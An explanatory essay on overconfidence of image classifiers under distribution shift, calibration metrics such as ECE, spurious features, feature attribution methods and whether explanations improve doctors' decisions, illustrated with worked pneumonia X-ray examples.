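# Overconfidence under distribution shift and the value of AI explanations

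## Confidence scores, distribution shift and explanations

A hospital installs a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, to look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from another hospital. For one patient the program outputs "pneumonia" with 90% confidence, and a doctor must decide whether to accept this prediction. At the hospital that supplied the images, the doctor could have looked up how often such predictions were right. Nobody has checked this yet at the new hospital, which has different scanners, patients and radiology practices.

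Some classifiers explain each prediction, for instance with a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that most influenced it. An overlay centred on a cloudy patch in the lung would reassure the doctor somewhat, perhaps more than it should, while one centred on a watermark in the corner would be a reason to distrust the prediction, even at 90% confidence. How useful the overlay is depends first on how far the doctor can trust the 90%, and therefore on where that number comes from.

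### Confidence scores and calibration

A neural network, the usual kind of classifier for images, first computes one raw output for each category. Raw outputs can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the raw output for category i. Suppose the network computes 3.2 for pneumonia and 1.0 for no pneumonia. The exponentials are 24.53 and 2.72, their sum is 27.25, and the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10. The category with the larger probability is the predicted label, and its probability is the confidence score.

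The softmax calculation doesn't take into account how often the network is right. It produces numbers that add up to one for any input, so even a photograph of a bicycle gets probabilities for pneumonia and no pneumonia, the only two categories available. Training ties these numbers to reality by adjusting the network to lower a loss, which measures how little probability the network gave to the correct labels. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates the standard result that the expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. But a network trains on a finite set of examples, and the paper notes that once the network classifies nearly all of them correctly, it can lower the loss further just by becoming more confident.

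Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. A classifier is calibrated if, of the predictions it makes at 0.8, about 80% are correct, and likewise at every other level. This is a property of groups of predictions, since any single one is simply right or wrong. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence score (say 0.8 to 0.9, then 0.9 to 1.0), takes the average confidence and the share of correct predictions in each bin, and averages the gaps between the two, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

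ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where Bₘ is the m-th bin, |Bₘ| the number of predictions in it and n the number of predictions overall.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 0.90 confidence on source data, the kind of data on which its developers trained and calibrated it, and 90 are correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0, and so is the ECE. On target data, the data on which the new hospital uses the model, only 60 of 100 predictions at the same confidence are correct. The gap is 0.30, and so is the ECE, because all the predictions are in one bin. If the model makes another 100 target predictions at 0.60 and 55 are correct, the gap in that bin is 0.05, and the ECE falls to 0.175, the average of the two gaps.

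The ECE ignores the direction of the gap, so an overconfident model and an underconfident one can get the same value. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) caution in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that the ECE also depends on the choice of bins and becomes unreliable on small test sets. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin. If half of the 100 source predictions at 0.90 concerned ward patients, with all 50 correct, and half concerned emergency patients, with 40 correct, the ECE would still be 0, although the confidence score would be too low for the ward patients and too high for the emergency patients.

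### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data. For a model trained on X-rays, OOD inputs can range from an X-ray taken on an unfamiliar scanner to a photo of a bicycle.

The data distribution can be split into two factors: P(X), how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X), how likely each label is for a given input. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) classifies shifts partly by which factor changes. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. This typically happens when the scanner is different. A given image still indicates the same diagnosis, but images that were rare or absent in the source data are now common. Covariate shift can make a classifier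 miscalibrated even though neither the classifier nor P(Y|X) has changed. If the new hospital used the model just described only on emergency patients, its predictions at 0.90 would be right 80% of the time.

Under concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the correct label for the same input changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of sorting news articles into local and world news. The same report on the Lyon city council is local news for a newspaper in Lyon but world news for one in Montreal. Abdelsamea and colleagues consider concept shift the most severe kind of distribution shift because the relation the model learned no longer holds.

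Prevalence can change too. Suppose half of the source images came from patients with pneumonia, and the classifier correctly assigns a probability of 0.90 to a certain kind of image. Patients with pneumonia are therefore nine times as likely to produce such an image as patients without it. At a hospital where only one patient in ten has pneumonia, the odds before looking at the image are 1 to 9. Multiplying by nine gives even odds, so the correct probability is 0.50. The network still outputs 0.90 because the image looks the same.

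In practice, a change of hospital rarely involves only one kind of shift. For example, Roschewitz and colleagues pair two large public chest X-ray datasets that differ in scanners, patient population and disease prevalence.

### Spurious features and why training rewards them

A classifier can also be accurate at one hospital for reasons that do not apply at another. It may rely on a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the source data but has no meaningful connection to it. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with a program that sorts photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so the background predicts the label fairly well, but a program that relies on it can mislabel a landbird photographed at the shore.

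Some misleading correlations exist in nature, while others come from how the data was assembled. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* (Huang, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2022) describes how a model trained on COVID-19 images pooled from several hospitals may learn to recognise a hospital's watermark and predict COVID-19 if that hospital had many cases. The paper also notes that severely ill patients tend to be X-rayed lying down, with the beam passing from front to back, while healthier patients stand and the beam passes from back to front. A model can then predict severity from the direction of the beam.

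Whether a correlation is spurious is partly a matter of judgement. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) finds four standards in the research literature: whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it generalises to new data, whether a human would use it, and whether using it does harm. An explanation can at most show that a prediction depended on the watermark. The doctor has to know that watermarks have nothing to do with pneumonia. It is less obvious whether the direction of the beam is a spurious cue, because it can indicate that the patient was too ill to stand, which is a sign of severe disease.

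Training rewards spurious features because it rewards anything that predicts the label. The network receives images and labels but no definition of a waterbird, so a pattern in the background lowers the loss just as well as a pattern in the plumage does. Often it lowers the loss more easily, because the background is simpler to learn or less noisy. Testing on new images from the same source may not expose the problem. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for regression models, that relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on new data from the source distribution.

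LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, worked out the mechanism in a small artificial case. The inputs are long strings of +1s and −1s. The true label depends on whether the first two entries agree, so neither entry predicts the label by itself. The third entry is irrelevant to this rule but matches the label in all but a small fraction of the examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that a two-layer network under standard training picks up the third entry first, and exponentially fast. The network then classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, which leaves little error to learn from, so progress on the true rule stalls. If the exceptions are rare enough, accuracy tends to 100% on inputs that fit the shortcut and to 0% on inputs that break it as the strings get longer. They also give preliminary evidence that with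 a constant share of exceptions, the network eventually learns the true rule but keeps the shortcut too.

If a network has learned only the shortcut, its output depends on the third entry alone, so its confidence score is just as high when that entry is misleading as when it isn't. The score therefore can't be used to tell the two cases apart. A list of the entries the output depended on would at least show that something is wrong with the network.

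### How feature attributions work

Feature attribution is a type of explanation that gives each part of an input a number for its contribution to the prediction. For images, these numbers are usually shown as a heat map. The two main families of methods are perturbation methods, which alter the input and record how the output changes, and gradient methods, which use the network's internal derivatives.

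*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the perturbation method LIME. Given an X-ray, LIME divides it into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each patch's coefficient is its attribution, and the doctor is shown only the most important patches of the image. For text or patient records, the result is a short bar chart. In the paper's example, sneezing and headache count towards a prediction of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The linear model approximates the classifier only near this one input and may be quite wrong for others.

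Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP starts from a base value, the average prediction when no feature is known, then reveals the features one at a time and measures how much each one changes the prediction. Since the order can matter, it averages these changes over all possible orders. The base value and the contributions add up exactly to the prediction. If the base value is 0.30 and the prediction is 0.90, a chart might show +0.15 for a cloudy patch, +0.05 for the patient's age and +0.40 for the watermark. The number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature, so in practice SHAP relies on approximations. One of them is LIME's regression with different weights.

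Gradient methods need access to the inside of the network. A gradient measures how much the output changes when an input value changes slightly. On its own it is a poor attribution, because an output can depend heavily on a feature and still barely change with small changes to it, as when a softmax probability is close to 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) addresses this problem with integrated gradients. The method moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline, usually a black picture for images, to the actual input. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies each pixel's average by the change in that pixel. The resulting values, one per pixel, add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and for the baseline. The resulting heat map is fine-grained, often a scatter of bright points.

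Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) produces a much coarser map. It uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, which holds a stack of small maps, each recording where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of a category's raw output with respect to that map. It then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. In the paper's networks, the combined map has 14 × 14 cells before enlargement. The doctor sees a blurred highlight over a region, which may be enough to tell a lung from a corner of the image but not a rib from the tissue beside it.

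Any kind of heat map shows where the evidence was, but not how the network interpreted it. The same highlighted area of the lung could accompany a correct reading of pneumonia or a misreading of a scar. All these methods also return numbers for any prediction, whether or not the numbers are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model actually used.

### Calibration and ranking

Besides calibration, a doctor could want a confidence score to rank predictions, with correct ones scoring higher than wrong ones. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) defines an ideal score as one that places every correct prediction above every wrong one. A hospital that sends low-scoring cases to a human reader would then catch the errors first. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023)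 applies it to confidence scores, where it is the chance that a random correct prediction has a higher score than a random wrong one, which is 0.5 if the scores are random.

A score can rank predictions well and still be badly calibrated. For example, a model might make 300 predictions on target data, 100 each at scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, of which 95, 60 and 10 are correct. Higher scores go with higher accuracy, and the AUC is a respectable 0.88, but the score is too high at every level and the ECE is about 0.40. The reverse is also possible. A classifier that gives 0.60 to every prediction and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0 and an AUC of 0.5, so its score doesn't help find the errors. *Calibration*, a 2019 article on medical risk prediction, reports that researchers check calibration far less often than ranking, although a model that ranks patients well may still overstate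 the risk for all of them.

Recalibration adjusts a model's scores after training to match its accuracy. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) points out that recalibration can't fix any ranking errors if it preserves the order of the scores. Temperature scaling, which divides the raw outputs by one fitted number before the softmax, always preserves the order when there are two categories but can change it somewhat when there are more.

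An inflated confidence score may still be useful to the doctor at the new hospital if the model's errors get lower scores than its correct predictions. In the example of 100 predictions, however, the 40 errors and the 60 correct predictions all have a score of 0.90. Lowering that score to 0.60 would make it match the model's accuracy, but the doctor still couldn't use it to tell which predictions were wrong. Heat maps might help with this if the errors were based on the watermark and the correct predictions on the lung.

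Can explanations help people or programs find the errors a classifier makes with high confidence scores when data differ from its training data? The measure of success is explanation value, which is how much decisions improve when an explanation is added to the prediction and its confidence score.

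## Why a calibrated score seems to suffice, and what shift changes

If the confidence score is calibrated, a doctor can use it to decide whether to accept a prediction. Suppose the doctor can either follow the model or decide alone, and that all errors are equally bad. Predictions with a score of 0.90 are right 90% of the time, so if the doctor alone would get 75% of these cases right, following the model is better. If the doctor would also get 75% right at a score of 0.60, deciding alone is better there. Choosing the more accurate option at each score gives the highest accuracy possible for a rule that uses only the score.

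The argument also works when some errors are worse than others. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, note that the best rule based only on a calibrated probability is always to act when the probability exceeds some threshold. If missing a case of pneumonia is four times as bad as treating a healthy patient, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of pneumonia is above 0.20, where the two errors have equal expected harm (0.20 × 4 = 0.80 × 1). They also prove that when doctors weigh the score against their own confidence, calibration no longer guarantees that trusting higher scores more is the best policy. They propose a stricter property, human-aligned calibration, that restores the guarantee.

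Some people use thresholds of this kind in practice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had 1,626 people judge reviews or answer law school admission questions with help from a model about as accurate as they were. In a sample of written comments, 90 participants mentioned using the confidence score, and about a quarter of them described a cut-off, usually between 80% and 100%. People who saw the prediction and its score did better than either the model or people working alone. Adding explanations brought no significant further improvement.

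*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports a similar result when people predicted strangers' incomes. Participants who saw confidence scores adopted the model's prediction more often when the score was above 80%. SHAP charts had no such effect, although only nine people saw them. Neither aid made the final decisions more accurate. One likely reason is that the cases with low scores were hard for the participants too, so their own judgment was little help. The doctor's rule should therefore use the doctor's accuracy on cases with that score, which may be lower than the doctor's overall accuracy.

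### Calibration holds only on average

A calibrated score can average over differences that matter to the doctor's decision, as it did with the ward and emergency patients. Suppose the model is 95% accurate on half of its predictions at 0.80 and 65% accurate on the other half. The score is calibrated because the average accuracy is 0.80. A doctor who is right 75% of the time follows all of these predictions and gets 80% right. If an explanation separated the two halves, the doctor could follow the model on the better half and decide alone on the other, for an accuracy of (0.95 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.85. The explanation value would be 0.05. It would be zero for a doctor who is right only 60% of the time, because following the model would be better in both halves.

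*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) accounts for such hidden differences by dividing a model's expected error into three parts. The calibration loss comes from the gap between the scores and the average outcomes, and the grouping loss comes from differences in the true probabilities of cases with the same score. The irreducible loss would remain even if the model gave every case its true probability. For squared errors, the grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities at each score, which is 0.15² = 0.0225 in the example with two halves. Raising or lowering the whole group's score can't reduce this loss.

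Nobody can observe the true probability for a single patient, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They divide the inputs into regions and, among cases with the same score, compare how often the label occurs in each region. They found grouping loss in widely used image and language networks, notably under distribution shift.

An explanation could reveal such subgroups, but so could the patient's age or a closer look at the X-ray. A doctor who could read everything in the X-ray would not need the explanation to find them.

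### Why an ideal agent gains nothing

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn this observation into a theorem. They describe a decision by the available actions, the unknown state of the world (here, whether the patient has pneumonia), the probability of each state, and a utility for each combination of action and state. An ideal agent knows the joint distribution of the state and everything it can observe. It uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each state is, then takes the action with the highest expected utility. If V is what the agent observes, *a* an action, *s* a state and *u* the utility, its average performance is

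R(V) = E_V [ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | V] ]

Let X be the input, Ŷ the prediction and Z an explanation computed from X and Ŷ. The theorem states that

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

so the ideal agent does equally well with and without the explanation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove this with a general theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, but the main idea is short. For a given image and prediction, the explanation is fixed. It would be the same whether or not the patient had pneumonia, so it can't change the probability of pneumonia, and the best action stays the same too:

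P(s | X, Ŷ, Z) = P(s | X, Ŷ)

Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* describes such explanations as a "garbling" of the information in the input. Processing a signal can lose information about the state but can't add any. The random choices in a method such as LIME add no information because they are unrelated to the patient, and including the confidence score adds none because the network computes it from the same image.

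Guo, Ustun and Hullman point out that, by the same reasoning, the prediction is also useless to an ideal agent who has all the model's inputs. The theorem doesn't conflict with the example of the two halves, because the ideal agent would know from the image which half a case belongs to, whereas the doctor in the example could not tell.

### What shift changes

The theorem holds for any joint distribution, including the one at the new hospital. An agent who knew that distribution would know the probability of pneumonia for every image there, so explanations would again add nothing.

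Distribution shift undermines the doctor's rule, which depends on calibration. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* lists this dependence as a limitation of showing people confidence scores. One small text classifier audited in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) had an ECE of only 0.037 on familiar data, but on a test full of misleading cues its average confidence was 0.876 and its accuracy was 0.663. Someone who is right 75% of the time and uses the rule would follow most of the classifier's predictions and be less accurate than if they had decided alone.

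Whether an explanation can help depends on how the doctor differs from the ideal agent. For example, the doctor may not know the target distribution. Predictions at 0.90 are right 90% of the time at the source hospital but may not be at the new one. A doctor who assumes they are may therefore hold a false belief, and the theorem doesn't cover agents with false beliefs. But uncertainty about the new hospital isn't enough on its own to make an explanation valuable, because an otherwise ideal agent can average over the possible distributions, weighted by how likely each one is, and the theorem applies to that average.

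Doctors also can't extract everything from an image. Guo, Ustun and Hullman consider a "misinformed" agent, who in effect sees a blurred version of the input, and a "misoptimizing" agent, who has the right beliefs but sometimes picks the wrong action. A feature attribution could help the misinformed agent if it is easier to relate to the disease than the raw pixels are. The misoptimizing agent could compare the attribution with the features that should matter to judge whether the prediction is likely to be correct. Doctors have these limits at the source hospital too, but a calibrated score partly makes up for them there.

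Finally, doctors may not know which features the network uses. A heat map depends on the network as well as the image and the prediction, but the theorem treats the explanation as a known, fixed function of only the last two. Two networks can give the same label and score for an image while relying on different parts of it, so a doctor can learn something about the network from a heat map that they can't learn from the score. An ideal agent still wouldn't benefit, because the patient's condition doesn't depend on which network the hospital installed. But a doctor who finds the image hard to read needs to know how far to trust the network.

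Several papers make parts of this argument. Bansal and colleagues observe that methods based on confidence scores make it hard to spot "unknown unknowns", errors that a model makes with high confidence. They hope for explanations that would show when a model's reasoning is suspect. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy contrast their income model, whose logic had no obvious flaw, with an image classifier that explanations revealed to be relying on snow. *AI, Take the Wheel?* (2026) holds that people need well-calibrated confidence scores to rely on a model appropriately, and cites evidence that explanations help when they reveal where a model might fail.

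### A worked example with two models

In this example with invented numbers, a hospital has installed either model A or model B, with equal probability, and the doctor doesn't know which. Model A bases its predictions on the lungs, and model B on a tag that shows which hospital took the image. At the source hospital, the tag predicts pneumonia well, so both models are 90% accurate, and both report a confidence score of 0.90 for every prediction. At the new hospital, A is still 90% accurate but B's accuracy falls to 50%, and both still report 0.90. The doctor alone is right 75% of the time at either hospital.

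At the source hospital, the doctor should follow the model. Learning that the model is B wouldn't change this, since B is also right 90% of the time there. The explanation value is zero, even though the explanation would reveal a serious defect.

At the new hospital, a doctor who follows every prediction is right 70% of the time, the average of A's 90% and B's 50%. A doctor who knows about the shift and these accuracies will therefore decide alone and get 75%. One who trusts the score will follow the model and get 70%. Suppose a perfect explanation shows which model is in use, and both doctors follow A but decide alone if the model is B. Each is then right (90% + 75%) / 2 = 82.5% of the time.

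The doctor who knows of the shift gains 0.075 because the explanation makes it safe to accept A's predictions. The doctor who trusts the score gains 0.125 by no longer accepting B's predictions. A well-informed doctor would gain nothing if their own accuracy were above 90%, because they would never follow either model, or below 50%, because they would always follow both.

Real explanations are less reliable. Suppose the heat map appears to highlight the tag in 60% of the images when the model is B, and in 20% when it is A. If the doctor decides alone whenever the tag is highlighted and otherwise follows the model, the accuracy is

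- with A: 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.87
- with B: 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.65

The average is 0.76, barely better than deciding alone. If the rates are 50% for B and 30% for A, the same calculation gives 0.74, which is worse.

| What the doctor does at the new hospital | Accuracy with A | Accuracy with B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every prediction | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Always decides alone | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
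| Uses a perfect explanation | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.825 |
| Obeys an explanation that flags B 60% and A 20% of the time | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Obeys an explanation that flags B 50% and A 30% of the time | 0.855 | 0.625 | 0.74 |
| Uses scores refitted on target labels | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.825 |

When the explanation flags 60% of B predictions and 20% of A predictions, the unflagged predictions are right about 77% of the time, slightly more often than the doctor. When it flags 50% and 30%, they are right about 73% of the time, so the doctor shouldn't follow them. This weaker explanation still flags B more often than A, but obeying it does harm because the doctor trusts the model whenever there is no flag. It would still help a doctor who would otherwise have followed every prediction, raising accuracy from 0.70 to 0.74.

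These figures assume that the doctor judges each image separately. A doctor who counted the flagged images could learn much more from the same heat maps. Over 200 patients, even the weaker explanation would flag about 100 images if the model were B and 60 if it were A. The count would be good evidence of which model the hospital had installed, and the doctor could then act almost as if the explanation were perfect.

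The hospital could also check some predictions against confirmed diagnoses. Of 20 predictions, about 18 would be correct with A and 10 with B. If the hospital refitted the scores on enough of these diagnoses, they would be close to 0.90 for A and 0.50 for B. The doctor would then follow A, decide alone with B, and reach an accuracy of 0.825 without any explanation, so the explanation would add nothing.

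Refitting works so well here because the hospital has only one of the two models, and all its predictions are equally reliable. Suppose instead that a single model reads the lungs in half of the patients and the tag in the other half, with the same accuracies as before and a score of 0.90 throughout. Refitting would lower every score to 0.70, which would fix the calibration but leave the grouping loss. The doctor would then decide alone and be right 75% of the time, while a perfect explanation would still raise the accuracy to 82.5%.

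### What the doctor has to know

In the example, the doctor knows that a hospital tag is not a sign of pneumonia. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that explanations can't reveal errors without such knowledge. They prove that once people see a model's prediction, an explanation derived only from the model can't improve their understanding of the task or of the model's errors unless they have some intuitions about the task. Their example is an alien who has to sort texts by topic but knows no human language. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model associates this string with sport, but not whether it should.

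The necessary intuitions can be about relevance (whether the model should use a feature at all) or mechanism (whether the feature points towards the right label). A doctor who sees a highlighted hospital tag needs only an intuition about relevance. A highlighted heart would be harder to judge, because the doctor would need to know whether its appearance counts for or against pneumonia.

Chen and colleagues also note that explanations have no practical use for an individual decision if the person already knows the right answer. An explanation is therefore most likely to help someone who can recognise an irrelevant feature but can't make the diagnosis reliably. In the example, the doctor is right only 75% of the time but easily recognises the tag.

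Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that knowing how a model reached its prediction does little to help people with individual decisions. In their view, an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person check the answer. If a program classifies a maze as solvable and marks a path out, anyone can trace the path to check the answer. A heat map over an X-ray does not allow this kind of check. Fok and Weld accept that explanations of a model's reasoning may help developers find faults or predict how well it will generalise. They also accept that, at best, an explanation may reveal an obvious mismatch that leads someone to reject a prediction, but they think people will often explain such mismatches away.

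Their evidence is a comparison of 29 experimental results. In the five where explanations let people check the answer, the person and the model together outperformed either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the pair also outperformed either alone when people saw just predictions and confidence scores. This is a demanding test, since an explanation can improve decisions without making the pair better than the model. The test also differs from the situation of the doctor, who doesn't know whether a score still means what it did at the source hospital.

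Guo, Ustun and Hullman reply that Fok and Weld overlook the correlations between explanations, predictions and inputs. The two-model example supports the reply. A doctor who sees that B relied on the tag knows that their own judgement is more likely to be right, even though they can't tell whether B's prediction is wrong, since half of B's predictions are correct. With a perfect explanation, the doctor reaches 82.5% accuracy, more than either the doctor alone (75%) or the model alone (70% on average). So an explanation can help even if nobody can use it to check the answer, although the example can't show that people would use it correctly.

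A heat map can also make people more willing to accept a prediction without giving them a good reason to. Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to identify fake hotel reviews with a model's help. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model improved their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words improved it by 7. According to Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, explanations in that experiment tended to make people more willing to accept both correct and incorrect predictions. The model was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%, so almost anything that made them follow it would have improved their accuracy.

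In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate. Participants got 49.8% of the answers right after seeing the model's prediction and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations often improved decisions when the model was right and worsened them when it was wrong, so the net effect was small. In the two-model example, greater willingness to follow the model would do no harm at the source hospital, but at the new one it could lower a cautious doctor's accuracy from 75% to 70%.

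## How confidence behaves on shifted inputs

In the two-model example, both models' confidence stayed at 0.90 at the new hospital, although one model's accuracy had fallen to 50%. Researchers test whether real classifiers behave like this by training them on one set of data and then comparing their confidence with their accuracy on altered or new inputs.

### Early tests with corrupted data

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed was the first large comparison of this kind. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blur or noise, at five intensities each. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the correct label stays the same. They also tested classifiers that sort newsgroup posts,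 predict clicks on advertisements and identify bacteria from DNA. They shifted the advertising data by replacing some entries with random ones.

The study compared plain softmax scores with temperature scaling and with several methods that average many predictions. These included an ensemble of ten separately trained networks and dropout, which runs a single network many times with random parts switched off.

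Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortions became stronger, whichever method produced the scores. Good calibration on clean data was a poor guide to calibration on distorted data. Temperature scaling gave well-calibrated scores on clean CIFAR-10 images, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.049 for the median distortion and at least 0.180 for the worst quarter. The unscaled scores had higher errors, at 0.127 and 0.288. On the advertising data, temperature scaling made calibration worse, with a median ECE of 0.113 compared with 0.097 for the unscaled scores. Ensembles did best in most of the tests. Making a single network larger didn't help with medium or strong distortions.

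Calibration can also worsen without artificial distortions, when inputs come from a different dataset. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) describes a network trained to read digits from two datasets, one of them photographs of house numbers, and calibrated on that source data. Its ECE was 1.5% on the source datasets and 16.2% on a third digit dataset.

### Why confidence can approach 1 far from the training data

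Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that high confidence on very unfamiliar inputs is built into a common type of network. In a ReLU network, each unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The theorem states that for almost any input x, multiplying x by a large enough number α brings the confidence score as close to 1 as one likes:

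maxₖ pₖ(αx) → 1 as α → ∞

where pₖ is the softmax probability of category k.

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. The network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region a linear formula gives every raw output. An input that moves outwards in a straight line crosses a finite number of boundaries and then stays in one region. From there on, each raw output changes at a constant rate. Unless two categories have exactly the same rate, one category's output exceeds the others by an ever larger margin. The softmax function depends only on these margins, so that category's probability approaches 1.

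If there are two categories and their raw outputs differ by 0.2α, the confidence score is 0.55 at α = 1, 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50. Dividing the raw outputs by a fixed temperature only delays the rise. Hein and colleagues also show that radial basis function networks don't have this problem. Each unit in such a network responds less the further an input is from a stored training example, so the probabilities become almost equal far from all the stored examples.

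The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues therefore tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on images of random noise. They multiplied the pixel values until the classifier was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of about 8. When they brought the values back into the permitted range, the classifier was still more than 95% confident on nearly all of these images.

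They also gave the same classifier photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten categories. Its average confidence was 0.80, compared with 0.95 on its usual test images, even though every prediction on the house numbers was wrong. An X-ray from a new scanner differs far less from the X-rays a model was trained on than a house number differs from a picture of an animal, and the theorem gives no information about such small shifts.

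### Newer image classifiers start out underconfident

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found a different pattern in newer networks. They compared three older architectures (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). All three newer models had first been trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories.

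On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. The newer models' confidence scores were too low. If ConvNeXt's were too low at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 0.77.

Hekler and colleagues note that this kind of caution may be preferable to overconfidence in medicine. But it can also lead doctors to reject predictions that are more accurate than their own. For example, a doctor who is right 80% of the time would reject predictions with a score of 0.77, even if 86% of them were correct.

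The researchers then tested the models on three kinds of shifted images:

- ImageNet-C contains distorted copies of the original photographs, with 19 types of distortion at five severities, or 95 datasets in all. The older models' ECE rose with severity. The newer models' ECE fell, even though their accuracy fell too.
- ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 new photographs that its creators collected by the original procedure. The ECE changed by between −0.022 and −0.037 for the newer models and by between +0.016 and +0.051 for the older ones.
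- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 undistorted photographs that its creators chose because a ResNet misclassified them. The older models' calibration got much worse, while the newer models' ECE stayed about the same. This comparison is hard on the ResNet, since the images were picked to defeat that architecture.

### Confidence relative to accuracy

A falling ECE can be reconciled with the earlier finding that shift makes classifiers overconfident by looking at the gap between average confidence and accuracy. This gap is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that the calibration error is at least as large as the gap's absolute value. The two are equal if the scores err in the same direction at every confidence level.

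Suppose a shift raises the gap between confidence and accuracy (confidence minus accuracy) by 0.06. An older model that starts at +0.04 ends at +0.10, and its calibration error more than doubles. A newer model that starts at −0.09 ends at −0.03, and its calibration error falls by two thirds. Both models become more confident relative to their accuracy, but the newer model's calibration improves because it started out underconfident.

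Hekler and colleagues found that confidence rose relative to accuracy on shifted data in all six architectures they tested, though the rise was small in the newer ones. Classifiers do not always become overconfident under shift, however, since ConvNeXt remained underconfident even when the shift was severe.

Even the weaker claim does not always hold. Distorting an image makes it harder to classify, and ImageNet-A consists of difficult photographs by design, but a shift towards easier inputs can make a classifier underconfident. The classifier in the earlier example is right about every ward patient it scores at 0.90, so it would become underconfident if it moved to a hospital with only ward patients.

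Recalibrating on source data removes the margin of caution. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 on ordinary ImageNet photographs by raising its confidence scores. After recalibration, the newer model in the invented example would start at 0 and end at +0.06, twice its final error without recalibration. Temperature scaling had a similar effect on EVA, raising its ECE on the distorted images by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5, compared with leaving the scores alone.

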